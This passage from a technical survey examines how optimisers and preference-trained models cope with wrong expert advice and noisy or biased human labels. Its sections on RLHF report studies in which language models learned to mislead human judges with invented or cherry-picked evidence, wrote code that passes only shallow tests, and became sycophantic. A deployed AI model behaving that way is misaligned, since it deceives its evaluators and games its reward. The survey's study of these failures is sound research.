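CoExBO reaches a similar guarantee by a different route. The expert compares pairs of candidates, and a statistical model turns the answers into a prediction μ_E(x) with variance σ_E²(x), alongside the surrogate's own prediction μ(x) with variance σ²(x). The method averages the two predictions, giving the expert's the weight

w = σ² / (σ² + σ_E² + γt²σ²).

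Without the last term, this would be the usual rule for combining two estimates, in which the more certain one gets more weight. The term γt²σ² makes the expert look less certain at every step t. Even an expert whose model has no uncertainty gets a weight of only 1/(1 + γt²). With γ = 0.1, that is 0.91 at the first step, 0.09 at the tenth and 0.01 at the thirtieth.

Adachi, Planden and colleagues (2024) state in *Looping in the Human* that CoExBO converges to ordinary Bayesian optimisation even under extreme adversarial input. The formula shows why its acquisition rule converges, as long as γ is above zero and the expert's predictions stay finite. As with πBO, this result applies only in the limit.

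*Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications* (Luna Gutierrez, Ghorbanpour and colleagues, 2026) presents HL-MBO, which keeps this weighting. It replaces the Gaussian process with a transformer trained on related tasks, and the upper confidence bound with expected improvement. Luna Gutierrez and colleagues show that w goes to zero, so the method eventually chooses as the transformer alone would, which is what they mean by "no-harm". Their argument doesn't bound the regret that builds up along the way or show that the transformer alone would find the optimum. Convergence results for Gaussian processes don't automatically apply to a trained network.

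The distinction matters for HL-MBO's main application, laser fusion, where physicists can fire about ten shots in a day. With γ = 0.1, a completely confident expert has more than half the weight for the first three shots. A bad expert could therefore waste almost a third of the day while the guarantee still held. In simulated experiments, two physicists gave good advice. They compared 100 pairs of laser settings in about an hour, and HL-MBO then found the best setting in 4 shots, while the other methods took 9.

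Luna Gutierrez and colleagues also tested bad advice on six tasks, including the fusion one. Normally, the expert names a promising region, and the pairs to compare come from there. In the adversarial version, the pairs came from the region with the worst outcomes. HL-MBO did worse than with good regions, but in most tasks it still beat CoExBO and matched NAP, a method that also learns from related tasks but uses no expert. The comparison didn't include HL-MBO without the expert, so we can't tell whether the bad region did harm. In a separate test, the simulated experts picked the better candidate 50%, 75% or 100% of the time. That test left out experts who are wrong more often than right, the case the guarantee is meant for.

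Other methods have stronger guarantees. *LLINBO* (2025) uses a language model as the adviser and proves that two of its three variants have cumulative regret of the same order as an ordinary upper-confidence-bound optimiser, even if the language model is adversarial. The third matches it up to logarithmic factors. "Order" is how fast regret grows with the number of tests. A method with twice the regret at every step has the same order, so *LLINBO* reasonably calls this a minimal, worst-case guarantee.

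### A permanent cap

HapBO limits the size of the expert's influence instead of its duration. Giroux, Guay Hottin and Bonizzato (2026), in *HAPBO*, have a language model translate an expert's description, or its own knowledge, into a score u(x) between 0 and 1 for every candidate. They then multiply the acquisition value by

M(x) = 1 − α + α · u(x).

The trust level α is at most 0.9, so M is never below 0.1 and the expert can never rule out a candidate. Most of the experiments set α to 0.325, which lets the expert favour one candidate over another by a factor of at most 1.5. πBO's tenfold preference in the table starts far above 1.5 and falls below it at the 12th test.

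For expected improvement with exact measurements and fixed surrogate settings, Giroux and colleagues prove that the expert raises the worst-case bound on the loss by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − α(1 − u*)),

where u* is the expert's score for the best candidate. Only the score at the optimum matters, so an expert who gives it the top score doesn't raise the bound at all, however wrong they are elsewhere. As an example, take the lift-only expert's ratings for the four wings in the earlier table and rescale them so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. The best wing, at 6°, scores 0.53. The bound then rises by 18% with α = 0.325 and by 73% with α = 0.9.

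A constant α is riskier when the result of every trial matters, as when each trial is a patient's treatment. Giroux and colleagues prove this for the upper confidence bound with noisy measurements. Suppose option A is worth 1 and option B is worth 0.8, but the expert's low opinion of A halves its score. Once the optimiser's estimates of both values are accurate, A scores about 0.5 and B about 0.8, so it chooses B almost every time and loses 0.2 on each of those trials, however long it runs. If α shrinks in proportion to 1/t, the extra loss grows only logarithmically. Even with a constant α, the optimiser eventually tries A and so discovers the better option. Giroux and colleagues keep α constant because they judge a campaign of 8 to 30 tests by its best result.

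To test the effect of a hostile expert on a small budget, Giroux and colleagues placed the prior's peak at the worst configuration in each of 40 hyperparameter-tuning tasks and allowed 16 tests. HapBO lost ground at first and then recovered. Of the other methods that received the hostile description, only BORA, which consults a language model during the search, recovered better. Giroux and colleagues acknowledge that at small budgets a misleading prior can still leave HapBO behind an optimiser without one.

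They also varied α. With a good prior, every value from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered the final regret by about 55% compared with ordinary Bayesian optimisation. With the misleading prior, the final regret rose with α. In these tasks, a little trust in the expert helped about as much as strong trust, at a lower risk. Giroux and colleagues warn that in other problems the benefit of a good prior may grow with α.

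In the same tasks, HapBO's multiplier performed as well as πBO's with good priors and better with misleading ones. However, πBO started at the point the prior rated highest, which was the worst configuration when the prior was misleading, while HapBO started at a random point. That one test out of 16 may explain part of the difference.

### Letting the expert choose the order of the tests

The expert can also help without influencing any conclusion. *From Guess2Graph* (Hiremath, Janzing and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to causal discovery. Guess2Graph uses the expert's answers only to decide which statistical tests to run first, whereas the causal methods described earlier used them to change the learner's beliefs about the graph.

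Guess2Graph, by Hiremath and colleagues, builds on the PC algorithm, a standard method that starts with an edge between every pair of variables. The algorithm removes an edge if a test finds its two variables independent when some set of neighbouring variables is held fixed. With little data, every extra test of a real edge is another chance to remove it by mistake. Guess2Graph asks the expert to guess the whole graph and first tests the pairs the expert believes are unconnected. If the expert is right, false edges disappear early, which leaves fewer neighbouring variables to hold fixed, so the real edges need fewer tests.

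Suppose a variable in a real edge has five other neighbours, three of them connected to it by false edges. Each test holds a different subset of these neighbours fixed, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible tests, but only 2² = 4 once the false edges are gone. If each test had an independent 5% chance of wrongly removing the real edge, the edge would have a 19% chance of surviving all 32 tests and an 81% chance of surviving all 4.

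The method is consistent, meaning that the probability of recovering the true graph approaches 1 as the data grows, whatever the expert guessed. This requires statistical tests that become error-free with enough data, and the usual assumptions of causal discovery, including no loops and no hidden common causes. The expert's errors then don't affect the result, because error-free tests lead to the same graph in any order.

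A guarantee of improvement with limited data also requires the expert to be right about each pair with probability at least 0.5, and the errors to be independent and equally likely for real and absent edges. The expert's guess then doesn't lower the expected probability of finding every edge correctly, and that probability rises with the expert's accuracy. Equal error rates matter because most pairs in a sparse graph are unconnected. If 160 of 190 pairs have no edge, an expert who always answers "no edge" is right 84% of the time, but these answers leave the order of the tests random.

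The full guarantee applies only to a redesigned version, gPC-Guess. The original algorithm first tests every pair with no variables held fixed, then with one, and so on, which delays the removal of many false edges even when the expert has spotted them. gPC-Guess runs all the tests for one pair before moving to the next, so it loses the advantage of starting with tests that hold few variables fixed, which are more reliable. The guarantee is relative to the same redesigned algorithm run in random order, and doesn't show that gPC-Guess beats the original.

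Hiremath and colleagues simulated graphs with 20 variables and 100 data points, and scored the results by F1, which combines the share of reported edges that are real with the share of real edges reported. gPC-Guess was the most accurate method only when the expert was right about at least 70% of pairs. With accurate experts, its gains reached about 30%, compared with at most 5% for the version that keeps the original structure. When experts were wrong more often than right, F1 fell by about 8%, so bad advice can still make a consistent method less accurate when data is limited.

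Another experiment used a guess from Claude Opus 4.1 with 100 measurements of 11 signalling proteins. The guess raised gPC-Guess's score by 15%, to roughly 10 percentage points above the methods without it. Claude may have seen the answer in training, as GPT-4o may have in the earlier protein experiment.

### Advice that cannot change the best policy

In reinforcement learning, an expert can speed up learning by giving extra rewards for promising actions, but this can go wrong even when the expert means well. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) cite the example of a simulated cyclist that learned to ride in a loop, collecting the same extra reward repeatedly instead of reaching its goal.

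Potential-based shaping prevents this. The expert assigns each situation a potential Φ, and a move from s to s′ earns the extra reward Φ(s′) − Φ(s). A loop ends where it began, so its extra rewards add up to zero. Any route from start to finish earns Φ(finish) − Φ(start), the same total as every other route between those points, so the extra reward can't change which route is best. (If later rewards count for less, the formula multiplies Φ(s′) by the discount factor, and the result still holds.)

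The drawback is that people rarely think in potentials and would rather reward the actions they like. Dynamic potential-based advice (DPBA) accepts such rewards and learns from them a potential for every combination of situation and action. The original claim was that DPBA also leaves the best policy unchanged, provided the potential starts at zero.

Behboudian and colleagues found an error in the proof. The agent's learned value for an action equals the true value minus the current potential, so the agent must add the current potential back before it compares actions. DPBA instead adds back the initial potential, which is zero. Suppose the good action is worth 1.0 and the bad one 0.8, and the expert has been rewarding the bad one. DPBA reverses the sign of the expert's reward, so the potentials might be 0 for the good action and −0.5 for the bad one. The learned values are then 1.0 and 1.3,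 and the agent chooses the bad action. Adding back the current potentials restores 1.0 and 0.8.

They confirmed this in a grid of four squares, with an expert who rewarded moves away from the goal. The DPBA agent never settled on the shortest route, even with more exploration, while the corrected agent did. But when the expert rewarded moves towards the goal, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. The potential of an advised action keeps falling as the agent learns, so adding back the latest value takes away more than the earlier rewards had given.

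Their alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), doesn't change the reward. The agent learns the true values and the advice separately, adds the advice when it chooses an action, and reduces the advice's weight from 1 to 0 over C episodes. PIES found the best route despite the bad expert and learned faster with the good one. But Behboudian and colleagues chose C separately for each expert. Of the values they tried, from 5 to 50, the smallest worked best for bad advice and the largest for good advice. A user who doesn't know which kind of expert they have can't choose C this way.

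### Why policy gradient can discard advice

How well a learner can recover from bad advice also depends on its learning rule. Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2018), in *Directed Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, multiply the policy's probability for each action by the adviser's and rescale the products so they add up to 1. They compare learning rules in two small worked examples.

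In the first test, the agent can stay in the first room for a reward of 1 or move to a second room for no reward. The second room has one action worth 10 and another worth −10, and the adviser forces the agent to take the bad one. Q-learning values an action by assuming that the agent will take the best possible action next. It therefore values moving at 10, keeps entering the second room and loses 10 every time. Policy gradient learns from the total reward that actually followed each choice, which is −10 for moving, so it learns to stay in the first room. It can't disobey the adviser, but it can avoid the room where the adviser forces the bad action. SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that uses the action the agent actually takes next, also learns to stay.

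In the second example, there is one good action and one bad one, and the adviser gives the bad one a probability of 99%. Q-learning and SARSA usually keep a small amount of random exploration. If they explore once in 1,000 choices, the adviser's preference makes the agent take the bad action about 9% of the time. Policy gradient has no minimum amount of exploration, so it can make the bad action as improbable as necessary, but overcoming the advice takes a lot of training. To choose the good action 99% of the time, the agent's own policy must favour it by about 9,800 to 1.

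All of this holds only if the agent trains with the advice present and receives the true reward. Plisnier and colleagues ran experiments in a five-room maze, which mainly show that an agent learns faster with advice than with extra rewards. They base their case for robustness on the worked examples.

### What the protection costs

A fixed schedule also discards a good expert's advice, because an engineer who correctly prefers the best wing loses influence exactly as fast as one who is wrong. This does little harm if the surrogate has learned by then what the engineer knows, but it probably hasn't in a space with 20 settings instead of 3.

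Researchers study this trade-off in the theory of algorithms with predictions. They judge a method by its consistency and robustness, which Hiremath and colleagues summarise. Consistency means near-optimal performance when the predictions are accurate (a different meaning from the statistical one above), and robustness means a limit on the loss when they are poor.

A simple way to get some of both is to split the budget. The engineer could use 10 of the 30 tests on the expert's favourite wings and the other 20 on a separate, ordinary search. If the measurements are exact, the final result after all 30 tests can't be worse than the ordinary search's result after 20, however bad the expert is. If the expert's first choice is the best wing, the engineer finds it immediately. With the lift-only expert, the 10 tests would mostly go to steep wings and be wasted. Giving the expert more tests increases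 both the gain from advice that is only roughly right and the loss from advice that is wrong. HypBO, which Giroux and colleagues include in their comparison, similarly splits its search between regions the expert names and the whole space.

Cheung and Lyu's impossibility result for bandits suggests that no method can avoid the trade-off entirely without some limit on the expert's bias. But a method can improve on a fixed schedule by responding to the measurements. *Principled Bayesian Optimization in Collaboration with Human Experts* describes a method that has experts accept or reject each proposed test and adjusts how much it relies on them as data arrives. Its convergence rate is guaranteed to be no worse than without advice, even if the advice is adversarial. It also limits its questions to experts so that the number per test falls towards zero.

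FICBO responds to the measurements too, and with the lift-only expert it had about half the regret of πBO. But there is no proven limit on its loss when an expert is unlike those it was trained on. Splitting the budget would limit the loss. If FICBO chose 20 of the 30 wings and a separate ordinary search chose the other 10, the engineer would do at least as well as that search does in 10 tests, however bad the expert was.

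## What happens when the wrong feedback is the training signal?

When developers train a language model on human preferences, the annotators' choices define the reward, so the model learns to produce what they preferred, including what they preferred by mistake.

### How optimisation enlarges an error

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually maximises a learned reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, π₀. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the exact solution to this problem:

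π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(k · r(x, y)).

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, r is the learned reward and k is the strength of the optimisation, which is high when the penalty is weak. Real training only approximates this solution, but the formula is enough to show how a small error in r grows.

Suppose a user states a false belief. The starting model agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user the other 80%. One group of annotators shares a mild preference for agreement, so they choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, agreement then gets log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 more reward than correction, and each unit of k multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5.

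A second group prefers corrections 80% of the time, but careless clicks randomly reverse 30% of their labels. Their recorded choices still favour corrections, 62% to 38%. The table shows how often the trained model agrees with the false belief.

| Annotators | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared liking for agreement | 20% | 27% | 65% | 94% |
| Random flips | 20% | 13% | 2% | 0.2% |

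The second group's random flips weaken the signal, but training still moves the model in the right direction. Agreement falls to 13% at k = 1, compared with the 6% it would have reached with clean labels. Training on the first group's feedback moves the model in the wrong direction and turns a 60–40 preference into almost constant agreement.

Shapira and colleagues prove a general version, in which the change in any behaviour's frequency is proportional to the behaviour's covariance with exp(k · r) among the starting model's answers. A behaviour becomes more common exactly when it tends to occur in answers with a high exp(k · r). As k grows, the exponential gives more weight to the highest rewards, so a few badly overrated answers can determine which behaviours become more common, even if the reward is right on average.

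A simpler way to optimise is to draw N answers and keep the one with the highest reward. Suppose 1 answer in 100 gets the top score because of a fault in the reward model. With N = 5, the chosen answer is one of these about 5% of the time. This rises to 63% with N = 100 and to more than 99% with N = 500. The fault is the same in each case, but it does little harm when N is small.

How hard is too hard depends on the amount of data. Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that the true reward first rises with the square root of the distance from the starting model, then stalls or falls. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add the number of comparisons, M. In their model, the gain in true reward is at most

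σ · √(2 · min{D, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where D is the permitted distance (a Kullback–Leibler divergence), σ is the spread of true quality among answers and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Their advice is to let D grow with the logarithm of M, since a larger D risks over-optimising the learned reward. The logarithm makes extra data surprisingly weak. With p = 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the data's ceiling on the gain by only 38%.

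They tested this by replacing human annotators with a 70-billion-parameter reward model and training much smaller models on its choices. The predicted curve fitted well, and the same trend held when independent noise altered 33.6% of the labels. But the setup can't show what a shared bias does, because the large model's own reward counts as the truth, so if that model rewarded flattery, more flattery would be measured as an improvement.

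### Removing the effect of random flips

If the only errors in the labels are random flips at a known rate, developers can exactly cancel the flips' average effect. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) does this for direct preference optimisation (DPO), the training method behind SCOPE.

Take one pair of answers. Let A be the loss if the label gives the true order, and B the loss if it gives the reverse. When each label flips with probability ε, ordinary training minimises (1 − ε)A + εB on average, although it should minimise A. Chowdhury and colleagues instead combine the loss for the observed order, with weight a, and the loss for the opposite order, with weight b. For the average to equal A, the weights must satisfy

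(1 − ε)a + εb = 1 and εa + (1 − ε)b = 0.

The first equation makes the A terms add up to one A, and the second makes the B terms cancel. Solving them gives

corrected loss = [ (1 − ε) · L(observed order) − ε · L(reversed order) ] / (1 − 2ε).

Suppose ε is 0.2 and the model currently gives the true order a probability of 0.8. Then A = −log 0.8 ≈ 0.223 and B = −log 0.2 ≈ 1.609.

- If the label is right, the corrected loss is (0.8 × 0.223 − 0.2 × 1.609) / 0.6 ≈ −0.239.
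- If the label is flipped, it is (0.8 × 1.609 − 0.2 × 0.223) / 0.6 ≈ 2.071.

The average is 0.8 × (−0.239) + 0.2 × 2.071 ≈ 0.223, which is A. The ordinary loss would average 0.500.

The correction doesn't find the flipped labels. It pushes the model harder on every pair, including the wrong ones, and works because the right ones are in the majority. The price is a more erratic loss, with a variance for each pair of

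ε(1 − ε)(A − B)² / (1 − 2ε)².

The denominator shrinks to zero as ε approaches 0.5. The table continues the example. Its last column, 1/(1 − 2ε)², is roughly how many times as much data the method needs as DPO with clean labels, according to a bound that Chowdhury and colleagues prove for a simple class of policies.

| Flip rate ε | Standard deviation of the corrected loss | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
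| 0.10 | 0.5 | 1.6 times |
| 0.20 | 0.9 | 2.8 times |
| 0.30 | 1.6 | 6.3 times |
| 0.40 | 3.4 | 25 times |
| 0.45 | 6.9 | 100 times |
| 0.49 | 35 | 2,500 times |

At exactly 0.5 the labels are coin flips, and no formula can extract anything from them.

In the main experiment, GPT-2 Large learned to write positive film reviews from 10,000 preference pairs, 40% of them with flipped labels. A separate sentiment model supplied the true reward. After 1,000 training steps, the corrected method scored 0.99, the same as DPO on clean data. Ordinary DPO scored 0.88, and conservative DPO, which adds the reversed loss where the correction subtracts it, scored 0.83. The correction also raised the score from 0.78 to 0.94 when the researchers trained a separate reward model and then optimised against it.

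A perfect score at a flip rate that should require 25 times the data suggests that the task was easy and the data was more than sufficient. The researchers had also removed pairs with nearly equal rewards and injected exactly the kind of error the method assumes.

The flip rate in real dialogue preferences was unknown, so Chowdhury and colleagues tried four values and got the best results with 0.1. With Llama-2-7B, the corrected method improved the win rate over the starting model by 51%, compared with 46% for DPO. The gain over DPO is much smaller here, and it is unclear how much of it comes from removing errors.

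More recent methods try to judge each pair separately. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates how likely each label is to be correct, flipped or a tie. In tests with 5% to 30% of labels flipped, it did better than the other methods at every rate. According to *PORT* (2026), some robust methods discard a whole pair when only part of an answer is at fault, so it reweights individual tokens instead.

### When one false preference rules out the right policy

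Developers may be unwilling to assume that errors are random. *RoDiF* (Vatsa, Xie and Jin, 2026) assumes only that the share of false preferences stays below a stated limit. It fine-tunes robot arms' diffusion policies, which start with a random sequence of movements and refine it in a fixed number of steps. To apply DPO, *RoDiF* treats these steps as part of the robot's decision, so the probability of a movement is the product of the probabilities of the steps that led to it.

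Each preference can be thought of as a cut through the space of possible policies, separating those that agree with it from those that disagree. A learner that discards every policy on the disagreeing side of any cut will keep the right policy as long as all the preferences are true. A single false preference removes the right policy, and no later preference can bring it back.

Vatsa and colleagues state the same result for a learner that keeps whichever policies agree with the most preferences. That version needs an extra condition, because the learner drops the right policy only if another policy agrees with more of the labels. In ordinary DPO, disagreeing with a label raises a policy's loss but doesn't exclude it.

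Their remedy is conservative voting. Each preference gives one vote to every policy that agrees with it, and the learner keeps all policies with at least (1 − γ)N votes out of N. With ten preferences and γ = 0.2, a policy needs eight votes. If two preferences are false, the right policy gets exactly eight and survives. Other policies may survive too, and the rule doesn't identify which of them is right.

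For training, they replace the yes-or-no votes with soft ones between 0 and 1 and use the loss

L = −log σ( total votes − ν(1 − γ)N ),

with ν close to 1. Once the total is well above the threshold, the loss is nearly flat, so the policy has little to gain from satisfying the remaining preferences, which may be the false ones.

The next table shows how often the robot did each task in the preferred way, such as passing an obstacle on the left.

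| Task | Before fine-tuning | No false labels | 20% false | 30% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | 20.3 | 88.0 | 86.0 | 84.0 |
| Pushing blocks | 19.6 | 68.2 | 74.8 | 66.1 |
| Sorting blocks | 22.8 | 38.2 | 33.8 | 32.6 |
| Aligning a box | 81.7 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 86.3 |
| Stacking blocks | 26.1 | 51.7 | 42.9 | 41.1 |

Going from clean labels to 30% false ones lowered performance by 2 to 11 percentage points. With the standard DPO loss in the same set-up, results were similar on clean labels but fell more as the share of false labels grew. On the obstacle task with 20% false labels, the best of three other preference methods reached 70%, compared with 86% for RoDiF. One of those three, SimPO, reached only 43% even with clean labels, so it was already a poor fit for the task.

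Two features of the experiment made the problem easier. First, the researchers set γ for the obstacle and pushing tasks according to the corruption level they had chosen, which a user wouldn't know. (A fixed γ of 0.45 was good enough for the other three tasks.) Second, they created the preferences by pairing every preferred run with every other run and then reversing labels at random, so each run appeared in many pairs, most of them labeled correctly. An annotator who misjudged one run, however, would probably get most of its pairs wrong.

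Someone can also corrupt training feedback on purpose, changing the labels that will do the most damage. Ni and Lai (2026) analyse this worst case in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*. Their learner receives one labelled comparison per episode, and an adversary who sees the correct labels can flip up to C of them. A false label has the most influence where the learner has little other data, so the algorithm gives less weight to comparisons unlike those it has already seen. It sets each weight before the label arrives, so the label can't affect its own weight.

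Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound on total regret over T episodes is

√(T/α) + C/α.

The objective is the average outcome in the worst fraction α of cases, so α = 1 gives the ordinary average. Over 10,000 episodes with α = 1, the first term of the regret bound is 100 and each flipped label adds 1, so 100 flips double the bound and 1,000 make it 11 times as large. If the adversary controls a fixed share of the labels, the bound grows as fast as the number of episodes and no longer guarantees that the learner improves. Corruption does more damage when the objective focuses on bad outcomes, because lowering α to 0.1 raises the first term about threefold but the term for flipped labels tenfold. In simulations with four kinds of attack, the weighting consistently lowered regret compared with the same algorithm without it. The theory requires an upper limit on the number of flips,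 C, to be known in advance, and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features.

### Do generative flow networks resist noisy labels?

GFlowNets sample objects in proportion to their reward, so a single overrated object shouldn't dominate the samples the way it can when a policy only maximizes reward. *GFlowNets with Human Feedback* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2023) claims on these grounds that GFlowNets are more robust to noisy labels than RLHF is.

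The researchers used a tiny test in which a simulated robot starts at (0, 0) and takes up to 12 steps towards either of two goals, at (5, 10) and (10, 5). The labeller scores the robot's final position in five grades, with higher scores for positions closer to a goal. The researchers then added one false label, a score of 6 at (7, 10). The GFlowNet still found the right answers, while the reinforcement-learning methods mostly chose wrong ones.

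Proportional sampling can reduce the effect of this error without detecting it. In a simplified version with three options, the two real goals have a reward of 5 each and the false one has 6. A policy that maximises reward always picks the false goal. A GFlowNet picks it 6/16 of the time, or 37.5%, which is still more often than it picks either real goal.

Proportional sampling does worse than maximising when many objects are slightly overrated. Suppose there are two good molecules with a reward of 5 and 100 useless ones that annotators give a reward of 1 instead of 0. The maximising policy still produces only good molecules, but the GFlowNet produces a useless one 91% of the time (100/110). Cubing all the rewards would reduce this to 29% but raise the false goal's share in the first example to 46%. In molecule design, useless candidates vastly outnumber good ones, so slightly overrating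 many of them may well matter more than the kind of error in the first example.

Later theory gives the claim limited support. Yu (2025), in *Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior*, considers small errors that are independent from object to object, average zero and have variance s². The expected divergence between the distributions that result from the noisy and the true rewards is then at most

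(s²/2) · (1/R_min² + n/Z²),

where R_min is the lowest reward of any object, n is the number of objects and Z is the sum of their rewards. The lowest reward matters most. If it falls to a tenth of its former value, the first term becomes 100 times as large. Yu suggests adding a small constant to every reward to keep the minimum up, but this also changes the target distribution, as it did with the two molecules earlier.

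The bound doesn't show that GFlowNets are more robust than reinforcement learning, because it doesn't compare the two. Yu also notes that in real applications, the rewards of similar objects often have correlated errors, which the proofs leave out. If annotators double the reward of a whole family of molecules, a perfectly trained GFlowNet will produce that family twice as often relative to everything else.

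### Higher approval without higher accuracy

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measured what happens when a model trains on human judgement in tasks where the right answer is known. In one task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs. People judged outputs from before and after RLHF, with 3 minutes for each question and 10 for each program, and earned more money for correct judgements.

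| Task and source of the reward | Approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs that judges approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements on the same task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | +18.3 points |

The models' accuracy hardly changed. In the second row, the judges ended up doing worse than a coin toss. The models had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence for wrong answers, and to write programs that passed the tests a judge was likely to try.

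In the programming task, the error came from the judges' shared tendency to skip hard cases. In a pilot study, people tested a program with 2.4 simple cases on average, so Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This reward imitated the judges well, correlating with individual human verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). Training then produced programs that failed only on the hard cases.

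The models were small, with 7 billion parameters, and the judges were short of time. The judges would probably have caught more with an hour for each program, but annotators who label large datasets are often short of time too.

Sycophancy is the best-known result of a bias that annotators share. Shapira and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of human preference data, which found that people favour answers that match the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness. They tested whether reward models learn this preference, using questions to which a user had added a wrong answer or an unfounded challenge. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses for each question and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on 30% to 40% of the prompts.

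The reward favoured correction on most prompts. Drawing more answers and keeping the one with the highest reward increased sycophancy on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the others. Overall, a model trained with RLHF was more sycophantic than it had been before that stage.

Something similar happened in a widely used product, GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew an update in April 2025 because it had made the model too flattering and agreeable. Shapira and colleagues cite accounts in which the company attributed the problem to putting too much weight on short-term preference signals. This explanation fits the mechanism, though a developer's explanation after the event is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

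Shapira and colleagues also suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who asked the question rates the answer, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer an answer that shares it. They didn't test this. When a product's users give feedback, they are rating answers to their own questions.

### Why a flip-rate correction can make a shared bias worse

It is tempting to treat annotators' liking for agreement as one more kind of label noise and apply the corrected loss. For the first group in the opening example, who chose agreement 60% of the time, this backfires. If q is the observed share of choices for one answer, the corrected loss is lowest when the model's preference for that answer is

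(q − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

With q = 0.6 and an assumed flip rate of 0.3, the result is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. The formula counts most of the minority's choices as slips, so it strengthens the majority's view, which is mistaken here. The reward advantage of agreeing with the false belief grows from 0.41 to 1.10, and at k = 5 the model agrees with it 98% of the time instead of 65%.

Tuning ε on held-out labels won't reveal a bias that all the experts share, because those labels contain it too. More labels and trust weights don't help either. Conservative voting can also fail to rule out a biased policy. If two of ten preferences reflect the shared bias, a policy with the same bias agrees with all ten and the correct policy agrees with eight, so the vote keeps both.

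Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) show in *Learning Where It Matters* how much the pattern of errors matters. They corrupted a dialogue dataset by flipping labels either at random or according to length, so that shorter answers looked better. Dr.DPO, a method that models label noise, performed worse than ordinary DPO once the length-based flips reached 20%. Their own method, GAPO, held up better. It nudges the model's weights in the direction that most weakens its preferences overall, then gives less influence to the pairs whose preference weakens most. In their tests, those pairs had a disproportionate share of the corrupted labels. But the data otherwise favored longer answers. If nearly all annotators preferred short answers, the biased pairs might be the stable ones.

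Removing a shared bias takes information about what the bias is. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward whenever the model agrees with a user who is wrong. They derive the smallest penalty that keeps training from increasing sycophancy:

λ = max( 0, (1/k) · log(m₁/m₀) ),

where m₁ is the average of exp(k · r) over the starting model's agreeing answers and m₀ is the average over its correcting ones. In the opening example, λ is 0.41, which exactly cancels the advantage of agreement and leaves the model agreeing 20% of the time, as it did before training.

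They haven't trained a model with this penalty, although they cite earlier work in which subtracting a similar signal reduced sycophancy. The penalty needs a detector that recognises agreement, and a model under strong optimisation may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes just as it exploits the annotators'. The penalty also applies only when the user is wrong, so developers need prompts whose right answers they already know.

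## Do simulated expert errors resemble those of real people?

Simulated expert errors only partly resemble those of real people. Many simulated experts err most often on close calls, as people do. But they usually err independently of one another and follow a fixed pattern throughout, whereas people share errors, answer differently when the question changes, and adapt to the system they advise. This difference matters because training on simulated errors mainly prepares a policy for the errors its designers thought of, as FICBO's trouble with reversed rankings suggests.

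### The standard simulated teacher

In robot learning from preferences, the historical benchmark is B-Pref. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, simulated teachers because testing every algorithm on people would take too long. The teacher compares two clips of a robot's behaviour, and the program knows the true reward at every step. It produces an answer as follows:

1. If neither clip earns a minimum total reward, the teacher skips the question.
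2. If the two totals are nearly equal, the teacher declares a tie.
3. Otherwise, the teacher prefers clip i to clip j with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R_i − R_j))).
4. With probability ε, the program reverses the answer.

The third step is the Boltzmann model of choice, which is the Bradley–Terry model with an added rationality setting β. At β = 0 the teacher chooses at random, and at very high β they always pick the clip with the higher total reward R, where a step k steps before the end is weighted by γᵏ. A γ below 1 makes the teacher give later steps more weight. With γ = 0.9, the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry 65% of the weight.

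Lee and colleagues changed one setting at a time and tested two learning algorithms on four tasks. Both algorithms did fairly well with correct labels, but often did poorly when the teacher chose noisily (β = 1) or made random mistakes 10% of the time. Skipped questions and ties were much less harmful. On a four-legged walking task, they led to better results than perfect answers to every question.

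The 10% was an assumption, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that no single one of these teachers may match real behaviour exactly. Researchers still use the scheme. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) applies a version that alters 16% or 28% of the labels to make a scripted labeller more like a person.

### What the Boltzmann model leaves out

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives a respectable justification for the Boltzmann model. It considers a person who accepts options that are, on average, a certain amount worse than the best one. Of all the choice rules with that average shortfall, the Boltzmann rule has the highest entropy, so it adds no further assumptions about how the person chooses.

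However, for any β above zero, the better option is always the more likely choice, so errors cancel out if the learner asks often enough. The engineer who looks only at lift doesn't fit this model at any β. They always prefer the wing at 14° to the one at 6°, which would require a negative β, but they rank the wings at 2° and 6° correctly, which requires a positive one.

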